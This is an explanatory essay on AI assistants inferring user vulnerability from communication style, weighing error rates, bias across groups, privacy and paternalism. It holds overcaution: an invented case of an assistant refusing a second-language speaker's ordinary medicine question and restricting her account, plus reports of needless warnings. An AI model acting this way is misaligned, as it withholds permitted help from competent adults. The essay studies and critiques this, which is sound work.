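# Unequal errors when AI assistants infer user vulnerability from communication style

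## What it means to infer vulnerability from how someone writes

User-state inference is when an AI system uses a person's messages and behaviour to estimate something they have not stated, such as their age, distress or a cognitive impairment. Companies that run AI assistants use these estimates to look for vulnerability, meaning a condition or circumstance that makes a given answer more likely to harm this user than most users. For example, advice on fasting is riskier for a fourteen-year-old than for a forty-year-old, and an assistant that can tell them apart can answer them differently. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT already sorts accounts by predicted age. Such estimates may rely partly on communication style, meaning grammar, spelling, vocabulary, tone and directness rather than what the person is saying. But style varies with dialect, first language and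 disability as well as with age and distress. Text classifiers built for other purposes have made more errors with dialect speakers, second-language speakers and autistic or disabled people than with others.

In an invented case, Tigist is a 41-year-old hospital cleaner in Leeds who learned English as an adult. She has just given up night work and still cannot sleep at normal hours. At two in the morning she types to an assistant: "i am finish with this life of nights, too much for me. my teacher say ask first. i can take sleeping tablet with pressure tablet?" The teacher runs her evening English class, and Tigist wants to know whether two common medicines interact. The assistant treats "finish with this life" as a sign of suicidal intent, shows a helpline number and declines to discuss the tablets. Her short sentences and mention of a teacher also raise its estimate of the chance that she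 is a child, and a week later her account moves to a version for teenagers. A colleague who grew up speaking English asks the same question at the same hour, in idiomatic English, and gets an answer about the medicines.

ChatGPT sometimes applies teenage settings to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT's age prediction tagged some adults as teens during its global rollout. Whether writing style contributes to such mistakes depends on what information the system uses to estimate age and how it then uses the estimate.

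### From signal to restriction

The system reads signals, such as words or hours of use, and a model turns them into a score. The score is typically a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the user is to belong to a category such as vulnerable users. If the score is above a threshold the operator has picked, say 0.7, the system flags the user or message as belonging to the category. The flag then changes what the assistant does. Differential restriction occurs when this change leaves some users with fewer features, less information or more checks than others.

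Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a research system that covers most of this chain for Chinese-language dialogues. The system first checks whether the situation calls for an age estimate. If so, it returns a label (under 18 or not), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and short quotations from the dialogue as evidence.

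The choice of threshold reflects a preference between mistakes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that when a model outputs a probability, someone still has to choose the threshold that turns it into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more vulnerable users but also wrongly flags more of everyone else. The default for thin evidence involves the same choice. When a dialogue contains too little to go on, Zhang and colleagues' system returns "not a minor", though they add that this does not verify adulthood. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the opposite default, a safer experience whenever the company lacks confidence or information about someone's age. The default may matter more than the model for a user like Tigist, whose messages contain little solid evidence in either direction.

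The consequences of a flag vary widely. On Claude, Anthropic's assistant, a flag for possible suicidal thinking brings up a banner with helplines, which is briefly irritating if the flag is mistaken. A user who states an age under 18 faces a review that can close the account, so an adult flagged by mistake can lose access to the service.

Sometimes an assistant infers vulnerability without an explicit score or threshold. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the assistant to connect "subtle or evolving cues" within and across conversations and then to de-escalate, withhold harmful details or redirect the user. Enough evidence still changes the model's answer, but the point at which it does so is learned, and an outsider can find it only by sending messages and comparing the replies.

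### Four kinds of signal

An assistant can use four kinds of evidence to infer that a user is vulnerable, and each fails differently. Disclosure is a user's own statement about themselves, such as an age or a diagnosis. It is usually the strongest evidence, though people lie, and software can attach a true statement to the wrong person, as when a mother quotes her son or an adult remembers school. Topic is what the conversation is about. Homework suggests a child, but it also suggests a parent, a tutor or a woman in an evening class, and Zhang and colleagues warn against labelling adults as minors because their dialogue contains "school, family, or emotional vocabulary". Account behaviour includes the age of the account and the hours of use, which can mislead because shift workers also keep odd hours. Communication style is how the person writes. The features that might mark a child or a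 person in distress (simple sentences, misspellings, bluntness, missing words) are also ordinary features of many adults' English.

Tigist doesn't disclose any vulnerability in the message. Its topic (tablets) is worrying, it was sent at an odd hour, and its style is unfamiliar, but probably none of these alone would have been enough to infer vulnerability.

Real systems mix signals in the same way. OpenAI's published examples of signals for age prediction are general topics, times of day, patterns of use, the age of the account and the user's stated age. They don't include communication style, but OpenAI doesn't say the list is complete. Zhang and colleagues allow style as a weak cue, which counts only when several weak cues agree and no stronger cue contradicts them.

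Style can still affect the estimate when it is left off the list. A model that works out the topic of a message reads the same words that carry the style, and it may classify "my teacher say ask first" as being about school partly because of the grammar. If the minors in the training data write in short sentences with spelling mistakes, a model with access to their text can also learn that pattern, even if no engineer thought of it as a signal. One way to check is a matched-pair test, which compares a system's decisions on two messages with the same meaning but different styles, such as those from Tigist and her colleague.

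### Counting the errors

A classifier can make two kinds of error about a person. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the category whom the classifier flags, as it did Tigist. The false negative rate is the share of people in the category whom it misses. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the category. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the population that belongs to the category.

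Suppose an assistant serves two groups of 100,000 users, with 2,000 vulnerable users in each. Its classifier catches 90% of the vulnerable users in both groups, and only its false positive rate differs between them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 200 | 200 |
| Users who are not vulnerable | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 5% |
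| Wrong flags | 1,960 | 4,900 |
| Precision | 48% | 27% |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about half in group A (1,800 of 3,760) and about a quarter in group B (1,800 of 6,700). The system wrongly treats 2,940 more people as vulnerable in group B than in group A. Checking only for missed cases would reveal no difference between the groups. Pooling them would give a false positive rate of 3.5% and a precision of 34%, which describe neither group.

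A base rate of 2% is high for the rarer conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warned that both estimates might change materially as its methods improved. If the base rate in the example is 0.15% instead of 2%, each group has 150 vulnerable people and the classifier finds 135 of them. The number of false flags barely changes, at roughly 2,000 in group A and 5,000 in group B, so precision falls to about 6% in group A and below 3% in group B. OpenAI gives the similar example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the flags in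 our example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14%.

Whether 6% is tolerable depends on what the flag does. Many people think it reasonable to show a helpline to sixteen people to reach one who needs it, but restricting sixteen accounts for the same purpose is much harder to defend.

It is hard to judge a classifier from only one of its two error rates. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI's age detection mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. This false negative rate doesn't show how many adults the system mistook for minors, and an operator can always lower it by moving the threshold so that the system flags more people of every age as minors.

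### How an error becomes unequal

Nothing so far explains why group B's rate would be 5% when group A's is 2%. Suresh and Guttag identify six sources of harm in machine learning, three of which are directly relevant to this difference.

Thin training data is a familiar cause of unequal errors. If few examples come from a group, the model's predictions about that group are less certain and more often wrong. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias and note that a proportional sample does not prevent it, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still supply only 5% of the examples.

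Labels can also be wrong in a systematic way, which they call measurement bias. In their example, an engineer whose smile detector too often misses women's smiles fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her co-worker has a model that underrates female job candidates, but collecting more data on women doesn't help him because his labels are ratings by people who underrated women. Inferring a user's state can run into the co-worker's problem. Somebody has to decide which training messages "sound distressed" or "sound like a child", and a person who doesn't know the writer's dialect may misjudge them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. Hiring annotators from inside the community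 should help, but it does not guarantee clean labels. In one French test set that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers had marked 55% of the supposedly harmless examples as hateful.

The remaining cause is that a feature can mean different things in different groups, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. Sunny Rai and colleagues (2024) studied depression in 868 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, matched by age and gender. Participants filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in the white participants but not in the Black participants, according to the summary in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*. *Large language models for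 depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reproduces the main results. The predictions of a model trained on white participants' posts correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.392 for white people and 0.132 for Black people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Training on Black participants' posts instead gave 0.126 for Black people, which is no better. A shortage of data from Black participants does not easily explain this, since the two groups were the same size.

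De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied with another possible explanation, that Facebook is highly public and Black users in particular may keep signs of mental illness for more private settings. A conversation with an assistant feels more private than a Facebook post, so the gap might shrink there, but an operator would need to measure it to know.

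These causes need different fixes. More data helps with the first but does little for bad labels. Suresh and Guttag observe that hiding group membership from the model doesn't fix features whose meaning differs between groups. Giving the model the user's group may help, but the assistant would then have to ask about or infer the user's race or first language.

When a system applies one threshold to everyone, groups whose writing scores differently can be treated differently. Sabadin and colleagues ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the cut-off at 0.5 for both languages, it wrongly flagged 42% of the French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones. It also missed 54% of hateful sentences without slurs or profanity in French, compared with 25% in Portuguese. The test sentences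 were deliberately hard, so we can't infer much about everyday messages from these rates. But a single cut-off tends to produce more false alarms for groups whose ordinary writing scores high and leave more people unprotected in groups whose writing scores low.

### Three positions

Supporters of inference hold that an assistant should estimate vulnerability and add protection, because many of the users most at risk will never say so, and missing one of them is worse than protecting someone who doesn't need it. Opponents hold that a system should not judge people by how they write. Sabadin and colleagues make this argument most sharply, for content moderation. They want systems to judge a message by what it does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than by its surface form. Zhang and colleagues' design fits a position in between, which permits inference only when the situation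 calls for it and only if stated facts count for more than writing style.

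## The case for inferring vulnerability and adding protection

The first argument for inferring vulnerability is that an assistant can rely little on what users say about themselves. A child who wants the adult version of a service only has to type an earlier year of birth. Claude is for adults only, but testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds opened accounts by giving false ages, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, adds that people can use Google's Gemini without an account, which leaves no stated age to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts the number of ChatGPT users under 18 at about 100 million a week. OpenAI therefore treats a stated date of birth as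 only one piece of evidence, and its age prediction can move an account to the teenage version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

Users have no form field for declaring distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who cheerfully tells ChatGPT they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. A person in that state is unlikely to describe it as a symptom, so the assistant has to infer the danger. OpenAI admitted at the time that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

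### The same advice for different people

Circumstances other than age and acute distress can also make an answer harmful. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the safety of ordinary advice depends on who receives it. They used a language model to turn Reddit posts into questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and kept 48, such as how to lose weight without a gym and whether to pay off debt or invest. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, where "high" meant several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

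Three leading models of the time answered the questions without knowing anything about the clients. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, where 3 means somewhat unsafe and 5 means safe. It rated each answer first for an unspecified person and then for a client whose profile it was given. The average ratings for health advice were as follows.

| Model giving the advice | Client unknown | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
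|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

The ratings for financial advice fell by about 1.8 points for highly vulnerable clients, and rose somewhat for clients with low vulnerability.

One of the invented clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. Asked how to lose weight without a gym, the model recommended weekly weigh-ins, waist measurements and a steady calorie deficit, and mentioned disordered eating only in its last line. The judge rated this answer 5 for an unspecified person and 2 or 3 for this client.

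She could have mentioned the anorexia, so a second experiment tested how much such disclosures help. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, chosen either by asking professionals what mattered most for safe advice or by asking regular users of AI models what they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely matched. With five facts, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable clients shrank from about 2.2 points to 1.4 for health advice, and from about 1.8 to 0.8 for financial advice.

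Kempermann and colleagues stress the part of the gap that remained, but disclosure closed over half of the gap in finance and over a third in health. It is unclear whether people would volunteer five facts. The researchers chose five as an upper limit, and they asked people what they would share instead of observing what they shared.

The size of the original drop is also uncertain. Nobody checked o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and its instructions allowed it to take a point off for highly vulnerable clients, which could account for around half of the drop. Some of the harms are debatable too. The researchers fault one answer for telling a gig worker with credit card debt to put an inheritance into savings, although the answer's next step was to pay off high-interest debt. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, since weekly weigh-ins, for example, are a worse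 idea for someone recovering from anorexia than for most people.

The experiment doesn't test inference. The judge had a true and detailed profile, with an income, a medical history and a family situation. An assistant would have to guess these things, and grammar and spelling reveal very little about anorexia or card debt. The researchers recommend that evaluators rate answers against a range of user profiles. The case for inference also depends on an assistant's guesses being accurate enough to improve its answers. An assistant could instead ask for the information. In the gig worker's case, the assistant ended its answer by inviting him to share his debts, savings and plans in return for more tailored guidance.

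### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Supporters think missing a vulnerable user can be far worse than a false alarm, so they don't need the guesses to be right most of the time. Koh recalls the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American who killed himself in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot character on Character.AI. An adult's annoyance at seeing a helpline or losing access to violent role play looks small compared with a child's death.

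The case for adding protection can hold even when precision is low, provided that missing a vulnerable user is much worse than restricting someone who isn't vulnerable. Let *p* be the probability that a user is vulnerable, *M* the harm of leaving a vulnerable user unprotected, and *F* the harm of restricting someone who isn't vulnerable. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* if the user is restricted and *p* × *M* if not, so restricting is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An operator who accepts those weights should restrict even a user who is 90% likely not to be vulnerable.

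The calculation assumes, among other things, that the protection works. If it prevents only half of the harm, *M* is halved and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes Common Sense Media's tests of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about cutting herself, and no alert arrived. Other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder went on for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Some other safeguards worked, but identifying a child correctly is worth much less if the system then fails to detect the crisis.

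The other assumption is that *p* is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the system estimates a 6% chance that a second-language speaker is a child because her sentences are short, when the true chance for someone with her history is 1%. The system restricts her, even though by the supporters' own weights the expected harm from restricting her is about five times the expected harm from leaving her alone. A low threshold makes such mistakes more common, because a small overestimate can push an ordinary user over it.

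Misses also create pressure to lower thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI reported that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds so that protections would start when they should.

One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone the same protection. Koh quotes Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who proposes making youth safety filters the default for all users. Nobody would then lose anything because of a wrong guess about their age, but every adult would get a version designed for teenagers. Supporters of inference see it partly as a way to avoid imposing protections on most users. OpenAI, for example, says one of its reasons for predicting age is that it can then "treat adults like adults".

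### What OpenAI looks for

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Its announcement listed the account's age, the user's stated age, and hours and patterns of use as signals, and its current help page adds general topics of conversation. TechRadar reported that, according to OpenAI, the system also occasionally uses language analysis. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions this, and "language analysis" could mean anything from identifying topics to judging grammar. The signals may also change, since OpenAI says it uses the rollout to learn which ones improve accuracy.

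Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate teenage version, along with users who give an age between 13 and 17 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version adds restrictions, such as stronger limits on content about eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sex. Other features are closer to help. It steers homework questions towards step-by-step explanation, reminds users to take breaks, and can notify a linked parent in limited high-risk situations. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age.

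OpenAI's rule of defaulting to the safer experience when it is unsure fits the supporters' calculation, but it puts the burden of that uncertainty on users the system has little information about. TechRadar suggested that the rule would catch people who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about subjects that interest teenagers. Tigist, the hospital cleaner who writes at two in the morning and mentions her teacher, could be caught even if the system did not analyze her grammar, and grammar analysis would raise her risk further.

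### What Anthropic looks for

A small model scans active conversations with Claude and triggers Anthropic's helpline banner, which draws on a network of services covering more than 170 countries. This classifier flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thinking, so showing the banner to a novelist writing such fiction isn't an error by the classifier's own definition. The classifier would be a poor basis for restricting an account, because it doesn't distinguish people at risk from people writing about suicide or self-harm.

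Anthropic requires users to affirm that they are at least 18, and it reviews the accounts of users who later say they are younger. In December 2025 it said it was also developing a classifier to detect "more subtle conversational signs" that a user is underage. The classifier is more relevant here because it would go beyond what users say about their age.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced that the new classifier is in use, but some form of detection now leads to action against accounts. When Common Sense Media tested Claude in January and February 2026, Claude asked testers their age in some sensitive conversations but not others, with no clear pattern. It treated testers who dodged the question as teenagers. But even when there was substantial evidence that a tester was a teenager, Claude continued the conversation and the account stayed open.

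By May, Anthropic was pausing accounts. Seamus (2026), in *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, quotes an email from the company: "Our team found signals that your account was used by a child." The user eventually regained access with a state ID. The post doesn't give the user's age at the time, so it doesn't establish that the flag was wrong. The quoted part of the email doesn't identify the signals, which may have come from the new classifier, something the user had said about their age, or another source. In August, Koh wrote that Anthropic routinely analyses users' activity to determine whether they are under 18.

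The company's formal documents add little about the method. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that since 8 July 2026 the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the policy does not explain under what circumstances. Some blocks rely on app store data rather than inference from conversations. Certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers, and Anthropic uses that information to keep under-18s out of Claude's mobile app.

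### What is known about accuracy

OpenAI describes age prediction as "not perfect" and gives no error rates. The best-known figure is still that the system reportedly classed 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both take this figure from the Wall Street Journal. At that rate, if the system assessed all of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, about 12 million would get the adult version. The Decoder qualifies the figure with "at times", so the rate may have varied, and the system may have improved since the report appeared in March 2026.

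The evidence for the opposite error, placing adults in teen mode, is only anecdotal. TechRadar reported that this had been happening since OpenAI began testing the feature, a couple of months before the global rollout. Online complaints establish that the error happens, but they can't show how often. Even a low rate would affect many people. For every 100 million adults the system assesses, each percentage point of false positives puts a million of them in teen mode.

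Most of the other figures Anthropic has published concern Claude's replies. In tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, then its latest top model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects, such as research on suicide prevention. In longer conversations, its replies were appropriate in 86% of scenarios. The low refusal rate is encouraging for people who worry that a cautious assistant will refuse harmless requests. But Anthropic wrote the single messages for the tests, and none of the figures measures how often the banner classifier or the age checks make mistakes.

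The company's enforcement statistics don't settle the matter either. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. These totals don't show how many adults the company mistook for minors because they combine all kinds of violation, and the reversals exclude wrongful bans that were never appealed.

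No company appears to have published error rates for age or distress detection by dialect, language background or disability. OpenAI has begun adding evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, which report tests of its models, but these evaluations measure how well a model answers teenagers, not how well the system identifies them. OpenAI could at least count the adults who verify their age after being moved to the teenage version, each of whom is a confirmed false positive. That count would miss misclassified adults who accept the restrictions or can't complete the check. Breaking it down by group would also require knowing which users speak a particular dialect, learned English later in life or have a disability.

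## The case against judging users by how they write

The supporters' arithmetic works with any evidence that helps an assistant tell vulnerable users from others. Opponents doubt that communication style helps, and they would still object on grounds of privacy and respect if it did.

### Form and function

Sabadin and colleagues trace wrong flags and missed harm to the same cause. A content filter learns what harmful messages tend to look like and gives a high score to anything similar, including dialect grammar, affectionate swearing and reclaimed slurs. It cannot recognise harm that resembles nothing in its training data, such as a polite request to keep a secret. One community can therefore suffer both wrong flags and poor protection. If the operator raises the threshold to reduce the wrong flags, the filter also misses more of the abuse aimed at that community.

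Critics of judging users by their writing style would rather have systems judge what a message does. In their example, a 13-year-old receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It may be an attempt to cut the child off from her family if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

They also cite Röttger and colleagues' 2021 tests of four hate-speech models. The models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that included plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If they are right, more examples might fix much of the problem without changing what the filter judges. They reply that filters also misread African American English, a rule-governed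 variety of English used in many African American communities, although English has more training data than any other language, but a dialect can be scarce even in a very large collection of English.

The argument applies fairly well to assistants when the danger lies in the request. An assistant that judged Tigist's message by what she asks would answer her question about the tablets. It should worry more about someone who asks, in calm and idiomatic English, how many of the tablets would be fatal.

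It is unknown whether a system can reliably judge behaviour instead of form. Sabadin and colleagues tested only whether existing filters judge form, and found that five open systems mostly did. They claim that judging behaviour would work better, and more evenly across languages, but they didn't test this because suitable test sets don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams. The claim that wrong flags and missed harm affect the same people is also partly an inference, since most of the evidence on wrong flags concerns varieties of English and most of the evidence on missed harm concerns languages with little training data. The three researchers disclose a commercial interest in the answer, since two of them founded and help to run Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third advises it.

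The argument applies less well to age. A fourteen-year-old and a forty-year-old who ask the same question about fasting are behaving the same way. Even the danger of the message about the chats depends on who sent it, so a system that judges behaviour still needs some facts about people. The surface-form argument is a reason not to infer those facts from grammar and spelling, but it leaves open whether an assistant should estimate them in some other way.

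Supporters can reply that a weak clue still helps when an assistant combines it with stronger ones, which may be true on average, but the benefit can be very uneven across groups. Language clues like those in the Facebook study of depression improve the estimate for white users but add mostly noise for Black users.

### What users chose not to share

Disabled people often have to decide whom to tell about a disability and how much to say. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about how they make this decision with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair, to get suggestions for accessible outings,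 but had never named the underlying condition. Another mentions an anxiety disorder when asking for feedback on writing, but not when asking for help with a bibliography.

An assistant that infers a user's diagnosis takes away the user's choice of whether to disclose it. One blind participant thought ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from the material they processed with it. Taheri and colleagues call an inferred trait "a disclosure the sender never made".

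They analyse the interviews using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where the person shared it. On this view, an assistant can violate privacy without revealing a secret. Anyone who reads Tigist's message can see how she writes English, but she wrote the message to get an answer about tablets. If the system also uses her English to estimate her age and restrict her account, it is using that information for a purpose she didn't share it for.

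An assistant can also infer things about a user that are false. One participant did research for clients, and an assistant began to attribute the clients' details to the participant, even listing organisations the participant had never worked for. This mistake came from the assistant's memory, not from the participant's writing style, but a wrong guess based on style could persist in the same way. Users can't plan how to present a disability that a system has wrongly attributed to them, as they can with one they have, especially if it exists only as a score they never see.

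OpenAI accepts part of the privacy objection. When it announced age prediction, it called the plan "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. This position is easiest to defend when a life is at stake. Few people would want an assistant to ignore signs of suicidal intent to protect the user's privacy, and a helpline message that leaves no record reveals little about the user. Attaching a lasting label to the user is much harder to justify on these grounds.

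Seven of the 12 disabled users interviewed welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their bodies, because it saved them from explaining everything again. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell a person. The interviews therefore don't show that disabled users want assistants to know less about them. But for the most part they had chosen to share the information, and several objected when it turned up where it didn't belong. Telling an assistant about a disability also did not guarantee better answers. One participant had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy, and it suggested that they get up and take a walk.

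### Treating adults as fragile

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with a person against their will, on the grounds that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. The assistant's refusal to discuss Tigist's tablets fits this definition because she is a competent adult making an ordinary decision about her own health, and the assistant withholds the information she needs.

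On one influential account, described by Midtgaard, paternalism is wrong because it involves an attitude of superiority towards the other person. Refusing to answer Tigist could then wrong her even if a pharmacist answered her question the next morning. A classifier presumably has no attitude towards anyone, so the charge has to be against the people who decided to treat unfamiliar English as a sign that someone can't look after herself. Midtgaard argues that the charge doesn't apply to paternalism that responds to a person's lack of self-respect. Fox (2019) adds that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy, although the person they interfere with may still feel insulted. So an operator with good motives may deserve less blame for the mistake, even though it still leaves Tigist without an answer.

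A label can also make the mistake harder to correct. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object that calling a user vulnerable gives a system grounds to override what she says about herself. They want assistants to treat a user's own account "as evidence rather than as symptom". Suppose Tigist replies that she is tired of working nights and has no wish to die. If the system has already labelled her suicidal, it may discount the denial, since a suicidal person might say the same thing.

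Taheri and colleagues' interviews include some milder cases. One participant, who receives disability benefits, kept getting warnings not to put those benefits at risk, and proposed a setting that would let users declare themselves experts and turn such warnings off. Another has multiple sclerosis and is proud to be disabled. A writing assistant suggested changing their biography from an author "with" the condition to an author "despite having" it. But participants usually reacted to an assistant's failures with annoyance, and most of those failures involved forgetting a disability rather than being overprotective. The interviews therefore give only limited support to the idea that every unnecessary protection is a serious insult.

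The paternalism argument is weak for many of the users supporters most want to reach. Most people accept some paternalism towards a fourteen-year-old, and a man who believes two sleepless nights have made him invincible may be in no state to decide whether to drive. The argument's strength also depends on what the assistant does, because a helpline banner leaves Tigist free to carry on, while a refusal or an account restriction does not. The argument is strongest against restrictions on competent adults whom the system has flagged by mistake.

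Unequal errors strengthen the objection. Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, describe a dilemma for policies that cover social groups facing different risks. Protecting the groups equally may mean interfering more with the group at greater risk, which conflicts with showing equal respect for people's authority over their own good. An operator can't use this dilemma to defend restricting group B more often in the earlier worked example, because the two groups faced the same risk and the extra flags in group B caught no additional vulnerable users.

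### What an assistant could do instead

Rules that apply to everyone avoid singling people out. Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a distance*, argues that general legislation carries less risk of stigma than paternalism between individuals, because it discriminates less between people. Turner is writing about the state, but the point also applies to an assistant. If everyone who asks about sleeping tablets sees the same overdose warning and helpline number, nobody has reason to feel judged.

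A single rule for all users works well when it barely inconveniences those who don't need the protection. For example, an assistant can say in every answer about fasting that people with a history of eating disorders should avoid it. But if the safe response to a fourteen-year-old is to leave out the fasting plan, a single rule must either deny the plan to every adult or let some children receive it.

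Xu and colleagues, who oppose labelling users, also oppose restricting warm or emotional replies for everyone. They point to research in which companion chatbots supported isolated people and, in some documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts in students who had no one else to talk to. A uniform restriction would remove that help and could push people towards openly available models with less oversight. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) reports comments from users who also object to uniform rules and call for one mode for minors and another for adults.

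An assistant could also ask. If it asked Tigist whether she meant her job or her life, she could clear up the confusion in one message. But asking about a need is different from asking for a diagnosis. No participant in Taheri and colleagues' study suggested, unprompted, that assistants should ask about disability. One would have answered such a question, but another was uncomfortable with being profiled, and the researchers conclude that assistants should not ask. Questions also depend on honest answers, and a child who wants the adult version has good reason not to give one. And if the assistant questions only people whose English seems odd, it is still judging them by how they write, though a mistake does much less harm.

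Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes leaving more of the responsibility for protecting children to parents. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose asks Congress to require device operating systems to include a "child flag". Parents who chose to use it would switch it on once, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block that content. Chatbot companies would also offer parental controls such as time limits and content filters. Ambrose opposes compulsory age checks for all users.

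Nobody has to guess Tigist's age under this scheme, so her grammar can't put her in a teenage account. The scheme instead fails children whose parents never switch on the optional flag, or who borrow an adult's phone. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, also warns that parental oversight can be dangerous, because a guardian who monitors a child could be the person abusing them. Ambrose raises a similar worry about the CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill under which companies would collect logs of children's conversations. But Ambrose does not reject inference altogether, and cites OpenAI's age prediction as one of the industry efforts that other companies should build on.

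The remaining alternative is to respond only to risks that users state. Ambrose supports laws such as California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Such a rule would not necessarily help Tigist, because "I am finish with this life of nights" can look like a statement of suicidal intent, and someone still has to decide what it means.

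Supporters also reply more generally that people in danger often don't say so. Xu and colleagues argue that people who grow dependent on a chatbot usually feel that things are going well, so a system that waits for them to report a problem won't detect one. They think the main risk for children is that thousands of ordinary conversations will shape what a child expects from relationships. Because no single message reveals this, they conclude that the assistant has to rely on knowing that the user is a minor.

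This is a good reason to look beyond what users say about themselves, but a much weaker reason to look at how they write. Misspellings won't reveal a risk that never shows in the conversation, and they are much poorer evidence of age than a device flag or a stated school year. Supporters of using style would have to show that it finds enough vulnerable people whom the other signals miss to justify the extra false flags.

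## The case for inference with limits

The third position allows an assistant to infer vulnerability, but only when it has a reason to, and only from evidence that someone could cite afterwards. The response should be mild, and the user should be able to correct it. Supporters accept that some users in danger will never say so. They also think a guess based on someone's grammar is a poor reason to take anything away from them.

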